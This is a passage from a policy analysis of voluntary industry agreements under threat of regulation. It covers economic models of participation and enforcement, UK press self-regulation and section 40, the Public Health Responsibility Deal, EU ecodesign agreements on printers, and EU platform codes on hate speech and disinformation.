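| 100% | 9 | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 7 | 4.1 | 28.6 |
| 25% | 2.25 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 20% | 1.8 | None | No deal | No deal |

As the threat weakens, the number of signatories rises, because each firm will accept less cost and more firms have to share the work. If the threat weakens too far, the agreement fails. At 20%, even ten signatories would each have to pay 2 to avoid an expected loss of 1.8. For all ten to sign, the regulator would have to lower the target from 20 units to about 18, assuming the threatened tax was lowered to match.

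Segerson's (2018) review, *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, notes that some scholars think voluntary approaches work best with a strong regulatory threat. In the example, a stronger threat lets the authority secure a higher target but does not increase the number of firms that sign. Every firm in an industry may sign because the threat is only just strong enough to sustain the agreement, or because the authority has already lowered the target.

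The kind of threat matters as well as its probability. A firm facing the certain tax would lose 9, of which only 2 is the cost of abatement. That difference explains why five firms are willing to meet the target on behalf of all ten. If the regulator instead threatened a rule requiring each firm to abate 2 units, each would lose only 2. Meeting the target with nine signatories would cost each of them about 2.5, so all ten would have to sign. Dawson and Segerson show that free riding disappears in this case, but the agreement also has no advantage over the rule, because the firms would do the same abatement at the same cost under either. Agreements are more useful when the threatened rule is inflexible and firms could meet the target at lower cost by choosing their own methods.

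### Rewards for members and minimum numbers

An authority can also change what a firm gains by staying out. *The design of voluntary agreements in oligopolistic markets* (Brau and Carraro, 2011) models an agreement that lowers its members' costs, for instance through tax relief, technical help or shared know-how. Some of this benefit reaches outsiders. The firms compete in the same market, so a firm with lower costs can take sales from its rivals. Dawson and Segerson had assumed such effects were small.

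If outsiders receive the full benefit, no firm signs. In Dawson and Segerson's model, some firms sign even though outsiders escape the tax completely. Brau and Carraro attribute the difference to that model's fixed industry target, which means the agreement collapses if one firm leaves the smallest workable group. Without such a target, a departure only slightly reduces everyone's benefits, so each firm prefers to leave the work to others.

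Results change once the authority can reserve some of the benefit for members. Let β be the share that spills over to outsiders and δ the extra cost of taking part, relative to the benefit from one unit of abatement. When *K* firms sign and each abates *e* units, a signatory's cost of making one unit of its product falls by (*K* − δ)*e*, and an outsider's by β*Ke*. Signatories therefore have lower production costs than outsiders only if *K* is greater than δ/(1 − β). If δ is 0.5 and outsiders get half the benefit, two signatories are enough. If outsiders get 90%, at least six are needed, and if they get 95%, at least eleven. The number needed in practice may be higher, because signatories must also pay for the abatement.

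Once membership passes a critical level, signing is profitable for every remaining firm, and the whole industry joins. Reaching that level is difficult because the first few signatories would be worse off than the firms that waited. Brau and Carraro's remedy is a minimum participation rule, under which the agreement takes effect only if enough firms sign. An early signatory then risks very little, because it has no obligations until enough others have joined.

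Minimum participation rules are standard in international environmental agreements. Brau and Carraro cite a count of 122 such agreements, of which all but two had a rule of this kind and 22 required every negotiating country to join. They knew of no equivalent in agreements with firms. A coverage rule, which requires signatories to hold a minimum share of the market, would be equivalent to requiring a minimum number of signatories if all firms were the same size.

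If the regulator in the ten-firm example refused any deal that lacked all ten signatures, each signature would be decisive, as the fifth one was before. Each firm would pay 2 if everyone signed, and 9 if it refused and the deal collapsed. All ten would therefore sign, and the industry would spend 20 on abatement instead of 40.

A tax that falls only on firms that stay out would work even better. Denmark did something similar by charging a lower CO2 tax to firms with energy agreements, and Britain gave signatories of its Climate Change Agreements 80% off its energy levy. In the example, if each signatory had to abate 2 units, staying out would cost a firm 9 and signing would cost it at most 2, whatever the other firms did. Firms wouldn't need to guess how many others would sign. Dawson and Segerson explicitly set this case aside to study a threat against the whole industry, but the AI Act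 is closer to the case they set aside, since its duties also bind firms that don't sign.

Rewards for members can give existing members a reason to keep some competitors out, because no member has a cost advantage over its rivals once every firm belongs. Brau and Carraro therefore recommend that authorities keep membership open to all. They cite the European Commission's competition department, which stopped a packaging-recovery scheme, Eco-Emballages, from reserving some advantages for its original members.

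Brau and Carraro also find that signatories who choose their own level of effort may choose too little. Each firm knows that its abatement also lowers its competitors' costs, which makes it less willing to abate. If abatement is cheap enough, a compulsory minimum can benefit the environment and consumers, and even raise the firms' profits. Firms would then be no less willing to sign a stricter agreement than a lax one, but only where one firm's effort reduces the others' costs. That is plausible for shared technical knowledge, but less so for a commitment that only adds to each signatory's costs.

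### Paying for enforcement

These models assume that signatories do what they promised. But a firm could sign to help avert the tax and then quietly fail to make the promised emissions cuts. McEvoy and Stranlund's *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries* (2007) adds an independent inspector, paid for by the members, to Dawson and Segerson's model. The inspector audits members at random and fines those that emit too much.

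Members will comply only if the expected fine for an extra unit of emissions matches what they would save by not abating it. In the ten-firm example, five signatories abate 4 units each, and each would save 4 by not abating the last unit. If the fine is 8 per unit, the inspector must audit each signatory with probability one-half. Ten signatories would abate only 2 units each, so a probability of one-quarter would be enough. Both cases require 2.5 audits on average. A smaller group has fewer members to audit, but each has more to gain by cheating, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

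If an audit costs 4, the group's total enforcement bill is 10 however many firms sign. Five signatories would each pay 2 for enforcement and 8 for abatement, a total of 10. This is more than the tax would cost them, so their agreement fails. Six signatories would each pay a total of about 7.2, and their agreement holds. Paying for enforcement therefore raises the number of signatories from five to six. McEvoy and Stranlund show that, if the number of members is treated as continuous, any agreement that forms has more members when they pay for enforcement than when somebody else does. When only whole firms can join, a very small enforcement bill may leave the number unchanged.

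Higher enforcement costs can prevent any agreement. In the example, if they exceed 70, even ten signatories would be better off with the tax. Whether a larger membership is a good sign therefore depends on its cause, and the model doesn't support raising enforcement costs just to attract members.

McEvoy and Stranlund also tested the common claim that agreements are cheaper to enforce than laws. They found no saving if the agreement's inspector and the government are equally good at auditing and can impose the same fines. In the example, a tax with equally costly audits would cost 30, of which 20 is for abatement and 10 for enforcement. The agreement among six would cost about 43. If the government paid for the audits, only five would sign, and the total cost would be 50. An agreement can beat the tax only if its inspector is much better than the government at detecting violations or punishing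 them.

That advantage is plausible, since an industry may know better than officials where to look for violations. But the industry must also punish its own members, and the chemical industry's association had never expelled a member under Responsible Care. In McEvoy and Stranlund's model, the inspector collects its funding before firms choose their emissions, never makes a mistake in an audit, and always imposes the fine.

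### Hidden effort and unequal firms

Audits are little help when nobody can trace pollution to its source. For instance, fertiliser from many farms may run into the same lake, where the regulator can measure only the water quality. Segerson and Wu (2006), in *Nonpoint pollution control*, studied a threat to tax all the farmers based on the total pollution if they missed a target. In their model, the regulator did not at first know how the farms differed.

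Segerson and Wu found that the threat of a tax could lead farmers to meet a pollution target at the lowest possible cost without the regulator ever imposing the tax. But some farmers could also free ride, or the group could miss the target. A farmer who expects the others to fail does best to spend nothing on abatement until the tax arrives. Waiting no longer saves money if the tax also covers the period in which the group missed the target. Segerson and Wu show that a suitably designed retroactive tax makes the cheapest way of meeting the target the only stable outcome. They acknowledge that most taxes are not retroactive.

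Differences between firms matter even more when the firms can bargain over the target. In Dawson and Segerson's model, the regulator fixes the target before anyone signs, so a reluctant firm can stay out but cannot weaken the target. Manzini and Mariotti's *A bargaining model of voluntary environmental agreements* (2003) models negotiations with several firms and finds a "toughest firm principle", under which the firm most hostile to environmental control essentially determines the outcome.

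Suppose that, in the ten-firm example, abatement is ten times as expensive for one firm as for the others, the threatened tax stays at 2, and the regulator insists on ten signatures and equal shares. Under the tax, that firm would abate only 0.2 units and pay about 10.8 in all. An equal share of 2 units would cost it 20, so it refuses. It would accept no more than about 1.5 units, and if every firm's share fell to that level, the total cut would shrink from 20 units to about 15.

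If the regulator required nine signatures instead of ten, the other nine firms could still deliver the full 20 units for about 2.5 each, far less than the tax would cost them. The high-cost firm would free ride. The regulator could also keep all ten by giving that firm a smaller share. But if it could not check the firms' costs, every firm would have a reason to claim that its costs are unusually high.

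## Holdouts and exits in press, food and product codes, 1991 to 2024

A regulator can keep a code strict by going ahead without the most reluctant firms, but it must then decide how to treat them. British and European authorities took different approaches between 1991 and 2024. The UK Parliament passed a law to make it expensive for publishers to stay out of an approved press regulator, but no government brought it into force. The Department of Health let food and drink companies choose among pledges, so few had much reason to refuse. The European Commission accepted agreements on product design only from manufacturers that together held most of the market, and it could regulate if an agreement fell short.

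### A press regulator that publishers could leave

The Press Complaints Commission (PCC) replaced the Press Council in 1991 (O'Callaghan, 2013, *The Leveson Report*). It handled complaints against newspapers and magazines, and the industry wrote its rules and funded it. According to the Leveson Inquiry's *Self-Regulation of the Press*, a Code Committee wrote and amended the Editors' Code of Practice, and a separate body, the Press Standards Board of Finance, raised the funds. The PCC could require a newspaper to print a critical ruling but could not fine it.

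A publisher could leave the PCC by not paying. Richard Desmond's company, Northern & Shell, did so in January 2011, and the PCC stopped handling complaints about the Daily Express, the Daily Star and OK! magazine. The Independent reported that the PCC cost about £2 million a year to run. The finance board called Desmond's decision "deeply regrettable" but could do nothing stronger. Readers could then take complaints about these titles only to the publisher or to court.

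Later that year, the government set up a public inquiry under Lord Justice Leveson, after the News of the World had hacked a murdered teenager's phone. Desmond and his editorial director told the inquiry that they had lost confidence in the PCC's independence. Leveson thought this might be partly self-serving but found it easy to understand. Other newspapers had lost faith too. Alan Rusbridger, the editor of the Guardian, had already resigned from the Code Committee over the PCC's handling of phone hacking.

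If Desmond's explanation is true, Northern & Shell left because the PCC was too weak, whereas the usual worry is that firms leave when a code becomes too strict. The editor of the Daily Express also told the inquiry that the PCC "should have intervened" over reports about the parents of Madeleine McCann, a missing child, according to *Daily Express editor*, an article on Journalism.co.uk. The Express and the Star had published front-page apologies for those reports in 2008, so the editor was criticising the regulator for not restraining his own newspaper. But leaving also saved Northern & Shell its contribution, and there was no stricter regulator for it to join, so its departure doesn't show which motive mattered more.

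Leveson heard 337 witnesses and concluded in November 2012 that the PCC was no longer fit for purpose (Street et al.). Tambini (2012), in *Leveson Report*, calls the ease of leaving the PCC the "Desmond Problem" and considers Leveson's answer the most radical proposal in the report. Leveson wanted the press to set up an independent regulator, with legislation to deal with owners who would not take part. Tambini notes that Leveson was "absolutely clear" that this did not mean a statutory press regulator.

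The PCC had kept most of the press as members on terms that publishers largely controlled. Weak terms appear to have secured this wide membership, but nobody had offered publishers stricter ones, so the PCC's history doesn't show how many would have refused them.

### Making it expensive to stay out

The government created the Press Recognition Panel under a royal charter to approve press regulators. Parliament gave publishers an incentive to join an approved regulator through section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013. The UK government later explained that a publisher that had not joined could have to pay the costs of a legal claim even if it won, while members would be protected from costs.

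Suppose a claimant and a newspaper each spend £200,000 on a libel case, and the newspaper wins. The loser normally pays most of the winner's costs. Under section 40, a newspaper outside an approved regulator might have had to pay both sides' costs, £400,000 in total, despite winning. Like Denmark's CO2 tax, this would have penalised individual outsiders.

Most UK national newspapers joined the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which the industry launched in 2014 and which did not seek approval from the Press Recognition Panel. IMPRESS, a regulator whose members are mostly small publishers, won that approval in 2016. The Guardian and the Financial Times joined neither regulator.

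The Guardian's refusal is the most surprising. Cathcart writes that it became a leading critic of the PCC in 2009 and 2010. During the inquiry it proposed a radically new scheme, and many of its ideas appeared in Leveson's recommendations. By the time the royal charter incorporated them in 2013, the newspaper had become hesitant, and it later set up its own complaints arrangement. Early joiners of the American electricity programme had also helped write its rules, but the Guardian's case shows that a firm can help shape a scheme and still not join it.

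Section 40 suited a case like Northern & Shell's, where one publisher had left and the others remained. Once most large publishers were outside the approved system, ministers could not use section 40 without exposing much of the national press to the same costs and facing the publishers' organised opposition. The News Media Association's *Media Bill* (2024), a briefing for members of parliament, argued for repeal on behalf of companies with around 900 titles, including The Times, the Guardian and the Daily Mirror.

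In 2018 the culture secretary, Matt Hancock, told parliament that the government would not bring section 40 into force and would seek its repeal, the Law Gazette reported. He also cancelled the second phase of the Leveson Inquiry. The *Media Act 2024* repealed section 40 with effect from 24 July that year. Some members of the House of Lords objected. Lady Hollins wanted parliament to "create an incentive for newspapers to do the right thing", according to Press Gazette, and Lord McNally accused the government of making a deal with newspaper owners.

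The government's impact assessment, quoted in CMS's *Media Bill*, gave rising standards across the industry as one reason section 40 was no longer necessary. But publishers may have raised their standards partly to keep section 40 out of force, in which case the improvement is evidence that the threat worked. The assessment also predicted that no government would ever bring section 40 into force, even if it was not repealed, so by then the threat can't have worried many publishers.

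Because section 40 never applied, it is impossible to know whether it would have brought publishers into an approved regulator or driven some of them out of business. Inforrm (2024), a blog on media law, describes an attempt to test the claim that section 40 would put publishers at risk of financial ruin. The culture department refused a request for information, and the Information Commissioner ordered it to release material that included a September 2016 spreadsheet on section 40. The answer to the request arrived on 22 November 2024, four months after the repeal.

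The Independent Press Standards Organisation can fine its members, which the Press Complaints Commission could not. But it kept most of the national press while staying outside the approval system meant to guarantee its independence, and in that respect the industry gave up an external check to get wide membership.

### Pledges for every company

The British government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal in England in 2011. It covered food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work. Companies joined by signing the pledges that suited them, and could call themselves partners without signing the rest. A restaurant chain could promise to show calories on its menus, a food manufacturer to remove artificial trans fats, and a brewer to print alcohol units on its labels.

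With this much choice, companies had little need to hold out. The prominent refusals came from health organisations, including the British Medical Association, the Royal College of Physicians and Alcohol Concern, which declined to sign the alcohol pledges at the launch. They objected that the pledges were neither specific nor measurable, and that ministers had not explained what they would do if the pledges failed. Their absence did not reduce the programme's coverage of the drinks market, but the government lost the support of independent experts who could have vouched for the pledges.

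*Comparative institutional analysis for public health* compares the Deal with a similar Dutch programme. The Dutch programme drew its participants mainly from civil society, let them write their own pledges, and used monitoring to help them learn. In England the participants were mainly big businesses, the pledges were set from the top down, and monitoring was supposed to hold partners to account. The English programme was therefore more formal, although its partners still chose which pledges to sign and wrote their own progress reports.

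The Department of Health paid for an evaluation by a research unit at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine but had no part in designing it or interpreting the results. The evaluators interviewed 50 people, including representatives of partners, former partners and organisations that had never joined. Partners had signed mainly for their reputation and from a sense of corporate responsibility, and their pledges often concerned work they had started or planned before joining. The school's *Public Health Responsibility Deal unlikely to be an effective response to alcohol harms* gives the evaluators' conclusion about alcohol.

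A supermarket that already planned to put less salt in its bread could sign a salt pledge and keep it in full without the pledge reducing anyone's salt intake. The pledge might still matter a little, for instance if the supermarket would otherwise have dropped the plan when sales fell. Interviews can identify this pattern but are a poor way to measure it, especially as the evaluators chose interviewees for their roles and experience rather than at random.

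Of the cases here, the Responsibility Deal comes closest to using weak terms to attract participants, because a company could take part without changing its plans. The evaluation does not establish what ministers would have achieved otherwise. They might have secured stricter pledges from fewer companies, passed a law, or done neither.

### A minimum share of the market

The EU has used agreements with manufacturers instead of rules on the design of energy-consuming products. Under the Ecodesign Directive of 2009, the Commission has to act on a type of product if it sells in large numbers, does significant environmental harm and has clear room for improvement at reasonable cost. The Commission can either write a regulation or recognise an agreement among manufacturers, and it should prefer an agreement if that is likely to achieve the same goals faster or more cheaply. But as the legal campaign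 group ClientEarth pointed out, agreements do not bind manufacturers that have not signed them. Those manufacturers could continue to sell wasteful products while the signatories paid to redesign theirs.

The European Commission limited this problem with a coverage rule, a version of the minimum participation rule that Brau and Carraro proposed. From 2010 it required signatories to hold at least 70% of the market, according to an explanatory note to *On the voluntary ecodesign scheme for imaging equipment* (2012). The guidelines in its *Recomendación (UE) 2016/2125 de la Comisión* (2016) raised the minimum to 80%. The percentage refers to units that manufacturers place on the EU market or put into service.

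A signatory can leave with one month's notice. The others then have three months to prove that they still meet the minimum, unless their latest report already shows this. They must also update their figures every two years, and an independent person must collect or verify the evidence. These guidelines are not binding law, but the Commission uses them to decide whether an agreement is an acceptable alternative to regulation.

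An agreement with the minimum market coverage of 80% guarantees that only 72% of the market meets the requirements, because each signatory has to apply them to at least 90% of its own units. The remaining 28% could fall short without anyone breaking the agreement.

The coverage rule can also make it harder to discipline a large member. Suppose signatories hold 85% of the market, and one with a 10% share stops keeping its commitments. If the others expel it, their coverage falls to 75% and they may all face regulation, so they have good reason to overlook the problem. The 2016 guidelines therefore leave them little discretion. Under them, an agreement should require the immediate expulsion of a company if an independent inspector finds a violation and the company hasn't corrected it within six months of the report. Companies that repeatedly fail to report should also be expelled.

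### Printers and copiers

Seventeen manufacturers of printers, copiers and similar equipment signed an agreement in February 2011. Kodak left in October 2012 because it was about to stop selling the equipment in the EU. This kind of exit does not harm the agreement, since the company's products leave the market too. The remaining sixteen held more than 90% of the market, and the Commission recognised their agreement in January 2013.

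Coverage then rose further. In 2016 the manufacturers' association, EuroVAprint, put it at more than 99%, and its president said that over 97% of the manufacturers' printers met the agreed standards, according to ChannelBiz's *Printer makers slash energy consumption to please Europe* (2016). These figures could mean that the agreement worked very well or that its terms were easy to meet. The energy requirements came from ENERGY STAR, an existing voluntary label, so manufacturers already designing printers to earn it had little extra to do.

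The European Commission's *On the voluntary ecodesign scheme for imaging equipment* (2013) predicted that the commitments would save 130 terawatt-hours of energy between 2011 and 2020. ENERGY STAR covered the same products, so a fall in printers' energy use could be due to the label, the agreement or ordinary technical progress. The agreement did add some pressure, because signatories had to revise their requirements whenever ENERGY STAR published a new version.

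Fear of losing small manufacturers can hardly explain the modest terms. The signatories held over 90% of the market and the agreement required 70%, so several small manufacturers could have left without endangering it. Hewlett Packard, Canon, Epson, Lexmark and Brother dominated the market and had much more leverage, because coverage could have fallen below the minimum if the largest of them had left together.

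Monitoring was also light at first. The inspector judged compliance from data the manufacturers supplied, although it could audit them. The consumer organisations ANEC/BEUC (2014) complained that the agreement relied mainly on companies' own declarations and did not provide for product tests. They urged the Commission not to endorse a revised agreement until it had adopted guidelines.

When the guidelines came, they were considerably stricter. The inspector should choose products at random, preferably buy them from shops in different countries, and have an independent laboratory test them. It could also visit a company's premises with little or no warning if it had specific information to justify doing so. The signatories were to pay for all this, and each agreement's website was to name companies that failed to comply. National authorities, campaigners and consumer groups could attend meetings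 of the committee that ran an agreement, but only the signatories and the Commission could vote, and each had one vote.

### Why the Commission rejected a revised agreement

Energy use was fairly easy to agree on, because customers also benefit from lower electricity bills. Cartridges were harder, because printer manufacturers earn money by selling new ones and lose sales when another company refills an old one. From the start, signatories had promised that their cartridge designs would not prevent reuse and that their printer designs would not block other companies' cartridges. Environmental groups wanted much more, including printers that lasted longer. ECOS (2020) cited an analysis of over a million printers in use, which found that only about 4% had been in use for five years or more.

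In March 2020 the Commission announced that it would regulate printers and cartridges "unless the sector reaches an ambitious voluntary agreement within the next six months". The industry published its proposal in April 2021, about seven months after that deadline. According to *Imaging equipment and its consumables* (2022), a draft study for the Commission, the proposal improved on the existing agreement by bringing cartridges fully into its scope, setting rules to make printers easier to dismantle, and including a comprehensive list of spare parts.

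Among other objections, ECOS (2021) criticised a definition of cartridge circuitry that covered only unmodified chips and chips reset or replaced by the original manufacturer or with its permission. Many cartridges carry a chip that communicates with the printer, so such a definition matters a great deal to independent refillers.

Participation became less certain at the same time. In October 2021, the secretary general of EuroVAprint informed the Commission that Konica Minolta would leave at the end of the year. The letter, *Withdrawal of Konica Minolta Business Solutions Europe GmbH from Imaging Equipment Voluntary Agreement* (Saouli, 2021), gave no reason, but offered a study of the signatories' share of the hardware market "should the Voluntary agreement be endorsed". The guidelines required up-to-date figures with the proposal, before any endorsement. They also required the figures to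 cover every product category in an agreement, so a study of hardware alone would not have been enough once cartridges were included.

There is no sign that Konica Minolta's exit caused the agreement to fail. In March 2022 the Commission rejected the proposal because it would not achieve the EU's goals for reusing materials and did not comply with the guidelines, "in particular regarding the possible re-use of consumables", according to its *Ecodesign and Energy Labelling Working Plan 2022-2024* (2022). *The Voluntary Agreement for Imaging Equipment* (2022), by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, concluded that the proposal was unlikely to deliver the objectives faster or more cheaply than mandatory rules. The Commission had reached the opposite conclusion about the first agreement nine years earlier, when the main objective was to save electricity.

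A coverage rule protects an agreement against firms that stay out, but not against members that share an interest in weak terms. Almost every printer manufacturer had signed, and all of them had something to lose from easier cartridge reuse. The companies that would have gained, such as independent refillers, did not count towards the signatories' share of printer sales. A few holdouts therefore don't explain the weak terms. However, the published texts don't show what individual manufacturers asked for in private, so one or two of the largest may have limited how strict the terms could be.

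Manufacturers of complex set-top boxes ended their agreement in 2020 because the products were losing market share, while the Commission accepted an updated agreement on games consoles. More than three years after rejecting the proposed agreement on printers, the Commission was still doing preparatory work on the mandatory rules it had threatened, according to its *Implementation of the Ecodesign and Energy Labelling Working Plan 2022-2024* (2025). It had until the end of 2026 to adopt them under the old directive, along with rules for more than a dozen other types of product, and it warned that it might not finish them all in time.

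## Platform codes on hate speech and disinformation, 2016 to 2026

In 2016 the European Commission began testing how social media companies handled hate speech. Civil society groups reported hateful posts as ordinary users would, then recorded whether the company took them down. The Commission recommended a similar approach for printers that year, with inspectors buying them from ordinary shops so that manufacturers could not choose which machines went to the laboratory.

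### Test notices for hate speech

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed a code of conduct on illegal hate speech with the European Commission in May 2016. Michalon (2025), in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, counts 12 commitments in the three-page code. The main one was to review most reported posts within 24 hours and remove those that were hate speech. EU governments already had to criminalise public incitement to racial or religious hatred, so the companies were mainly promising to deal faster with illegal posts.

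Twelve organisations took part in the first round of tests at the end of 2016, and 36 in the seventh in 2022. A round lasted about six weeks. If a company ignored a notice, the organisation could report the post again through a channel reserved for "trusted flaggers", groups whose expertise the company recognised. The organisations sent their records to the Commission, which published the results.

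The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Conduct on Hate Speech on line* (2019) reported large early gains, but its *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) reported lower figures for both main measures.

| Results published | Notices reviewed within 24 hours | Posts removed, all companies | Facebook | YouTube | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% | 28% | 49% | 19% |
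| February 2019 | 89% | 72% | 82% | 85% | 44% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% | 88% | 80% | 36% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 63% | 70% | 59% | 50% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% | 69% | 90% | 45% |

The organisations could be wrong about what was illegal, so a removal rate of 100% would not be ideal. In 2022 Facebook disagreed with them about 15.5% of the posts they reported. The average removal rate also depends on which platforms the reported posts were on. Twitter received 30% of the notices that year and removed fewer than half of the posts. Without Twitter, the average would have been about 70%.

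Many of the organisations doubted that the tests reflected the companies' usual behaviour. Michalon surveyed them in 2019 (27 valid replies) and 2022 (23 valid replies). Asked to rate how well the tests reflected that behaviour on a scale of one to five, respondents gave an average of 2.70 in 2019 and 2.74 in 2022. The Commission told companies roughly when a round would take place, and some organisations believed that companies could recognise a test from an unusual pattern of reports. One participant claimed that nobody in the relevant departments took sick leave or went on holiday during a test. A Commission official accepted that the companies probably knew when they were being tested, but did not accept that this changed how they handled hate speech. If the organisations are right, the table shows how the companies performed when they were making an extra effort.

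The early rise may still include real improvement. Dailymotion and Jeuxvideo.com, a French gaming site, rewrote their definitions of banned hate speech to take part. Most of Michalon's respondents also thought the code had improved their contact with the companies. But signatories held 96% of the market by 2019, so there was hardly anyone outside the code to compare them with. Germany had also begun enforcing a law in 2018 under which large platforms could be fined up to 50 million euros for systematically failing to deal with illegal posts. Companies may have hired moderators because of that law.

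Companies reviewed 90% of notices within a day in 2020 but only 64% in 2022. This decline did not breach the code, because they had promised to review only a majority of notices that quickly. In the European Commission's *EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech* (2022), two commissioners urged the companies to devote more resources to the work. No further tests took place until November 2025, while the companies and the Commission renegotiated the code to fit a new law.

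The Digital Services Act (DSA) entered into force in November 2022. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including illegal content and harm to elections. The Commission can endorse a code of conduct under the Act, and following an endorsed code may count as a way of reducing these risks. Independent auditors check every year whether these services have kept the commitments they accepted.

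The revised hate speech code gained this status on 20 January 2025. The European Commission's *The Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online +* (2025) lists twelve services as signatories, including all the original members. X, formerly Twitter, was among them. But the companies' basic commitment was still to review at least half of the notices within 24 hours, a much smaller share than they had reviewed in that time five years earlier.

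In the first tests under the revised code, only five of the twelve services received relevant notices, according to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026). Those five removed 60.6% of the reported posts and reviewed 57.7% of the notices within a day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026). These figures are not comparable with those from earlier rounds because the Commission changed the method too much.

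The companies and the monitors also disagreed about what to count. Every service that received notices, except X, classed a significant share of them as disputed or mistaken, often because a monitor had used the wrong reporting channel. Of the 362 notices sent to TikTok, 241 were valid. In *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026), by INACH, a network of groups that monitor online hate, YouTube had the lowest removal rate, at 27%, though it had the highest in 2022. Because removal rates can change this much between rounds, a single round is weak evidence about any one company.

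### A code with 128 measures

Most false statements are legal, so a code on disinformation cannot simply promise faster action against crimes. The EU's first such code, in 2018, had 21 commitments. Mündges and Park (2024), in *But did they really?*, summarise criticism that it was vague, had no measurable objectives, and provided no independent check on the platforms' claims.

In 2022 the signatories replaced the EU's 2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation with a much more detailed text of 44 commitments and 128 measures. Commitment 27, for instance, was to give researchers access to data through an independent body that would vet the researchers. Its four measures were to help set up the body, help pay for it, share personal data through it, and run pilot projects in the meantime. For each measure, a signatory had to describe what it had done and, in many cases, supply figures. The largest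 platforms had to report every six months.

Each signatory chose which individual measures to adopt, whereas the AI code lets companies choose only among its three chapters. Some omissions were natural, since limits on message forwarding don't apply to a search engine. But a company could also leave out a subject because it was expensive or awkward, and still call itself a signatory.

Mündges and Park examined the first reports under this code, 859 pages in total, published by Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter in early 2023. Two coders separately graded the answers on each measure as poor (1), adequate (2) or good (3), and Mündges and Park settled disagreements. Google averaged 2.1, Meta and TikTok 2.0, Microsoft 1.9, and Twitter 1.0.

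Even excluding Twitter, the platforms left out at least some of the required figures for 58% of the measures that called for them. Some answers did not address the question. When asked how it helped users think critically about the media, Instagram described a campaign about privacy settings and screen time. Some of the reported figures were also hard to believe. TikTok reported that fake accounts equalled 0.0067% of its monthly active users, whereas Meta put its own share at about 5%.

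The grades measure how well companies reported, which is only loosely related to how well they fought disinformation. A platform could score well by describing a weak programme thoroughly. The signatories had also promised to develop indicators of whether the code was reducing the spread of disinformation within nine months of signing, but they missed the deadline. In a pilot in three countries, a company called TrustLab searched the platforms for terms associated with disinformation and counted how many results were false or misleading. Mündges and Park considered this too limited, partly because most people see posts in a personalised feed rather than by searching.

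### X leaves, and Australia removes it

Twitter had accepted the 2022 code before Elon Musk bought the company late that year. Its report in early 2023 had many empty sections, and other passages appeared to be copied from its website. It was the only major platform that did not send a complete report, according to The Irish Times' *Twitter withdraws from EU disinformation code, commissioner says* (2023).

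Twitter left the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in late May 2023, about three months before the main duties of the Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, said "You can run but you can't hide" when he announced the exit.

The exit ended Twitter's promise to supply regular data. PYMNTS's *EU's Breton Says Twitter Cannot Hide From EU Regulation* lists some of what signatories had to report: the advertising revenue they had kept from people who spread disinformation, the political advertisements they had accepted or rejected, and the manipulative behaviour they had detected. But Twitter had supplied hardly any of this as a member. Its defection began earlier, with the empty report, to which the Commission could respond only with public criticism.

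Under the DSA, X still had to assess how its service might harm public debate, elections and public security, and reduce the risks it found. It also had to publish an archive of its advertisements and give qualifying researchers access to public data. Outside the code, it could choose its own measures but had to be able to show that they worked.

In December 2023 the Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the Act, partly over its measures against information manipulation. Two years later it fined X 120 million euros over its paid verification badges, its advertising archive and its treatment of researchers. The disinformation code also includes commitments on advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, so the law did cover part of what X had abandoned. But the fine came two and a half years after X left the code, and it did not settle whether X was doing enough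 against disinformation.

Australia's voluntary code on misinformation had much less legal backing. The Digital Industry Group, a trade association, administers the code, and its independent committee hears complaints. In 2023 the campaign group Reset.Tech Australia complained that X had removed a tool for reporting political misinformation during a referendum campaign on Indigenous representation. X did not cooperate with the committee, which revoked X's signatory status that November.

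Unlike the association behind Responsible Care, the Australian committee expelled a member, X, but it could do nothing further. X no longer had any obligations under the code, and no Australian statute imposed equivalent duties. The Australian government proposed a law to give its media regulator powers over misinformation, then abandoned the bill in November 2024. X therefore lost little more than its signatory status in Australia, whereas in the EU it lost a convenient way to show compliance with legal duties that still applied.

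### How well the remaining signatories kept their commitments

The companies that stayed improved their reports in places, but large gaps remained. Botan and Meyer (2025) led an evaluation, *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, for the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers. It covered the January to June 2024 reports from Facebook, Instagram, Bing, LinkedIn, Google Search, YouTube and TikTok. Two reviewers read each service's report and, where they could, checked its claims against other sources.

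Botan and Meyer rated Meta, Microsoft, Google and TikTok on eight commitments about media literacy, researchers and fact-checkers. Of the 32 ratings in the summary, four were high, 16 partial and 12 low. Microsoft received eight of the low ratings, although Botan and Meyer advised readers to consider the particular risks of its services.

The high ratings are less reliable than they look. TikTok's media literacy work is rated high in the summary but only partial in the detailed chapter. Google's two high ratings, both for its work with fact-checkers, are partial in a later article by Botan that also drew on newer reports. The judgement that no company fully documented its work is much more reliable than the ranking of the companies.

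The EDMO evaluation also included a survey of 91 experts in 25 countries. They generally rated the companies' efforts poorly, partly because many knew of no activity in their own country. But Meta did fairly well with researchers and fact-checkers, while TikTok did badly, even though TikTok's reports had been rated higher than Meta's. This contrast suggests that a company's own account may not be a reliable measure of its cooperation. However, it rests on few cases, because the fact-checkers surveyed had 18 agreements with Facebook and only four with TikTok.

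*Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026), an article in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, looks more closely at the fact-checkers. It covers 41 of them in 21 EU countries, most in senior positions. These appear to be the same people who answered the fact-checking questions for EDMO, since both publications report 41 responses and 50 agreements with platforms. The article therefore adds detail to the earlier evaluation but does not independently confirm it.

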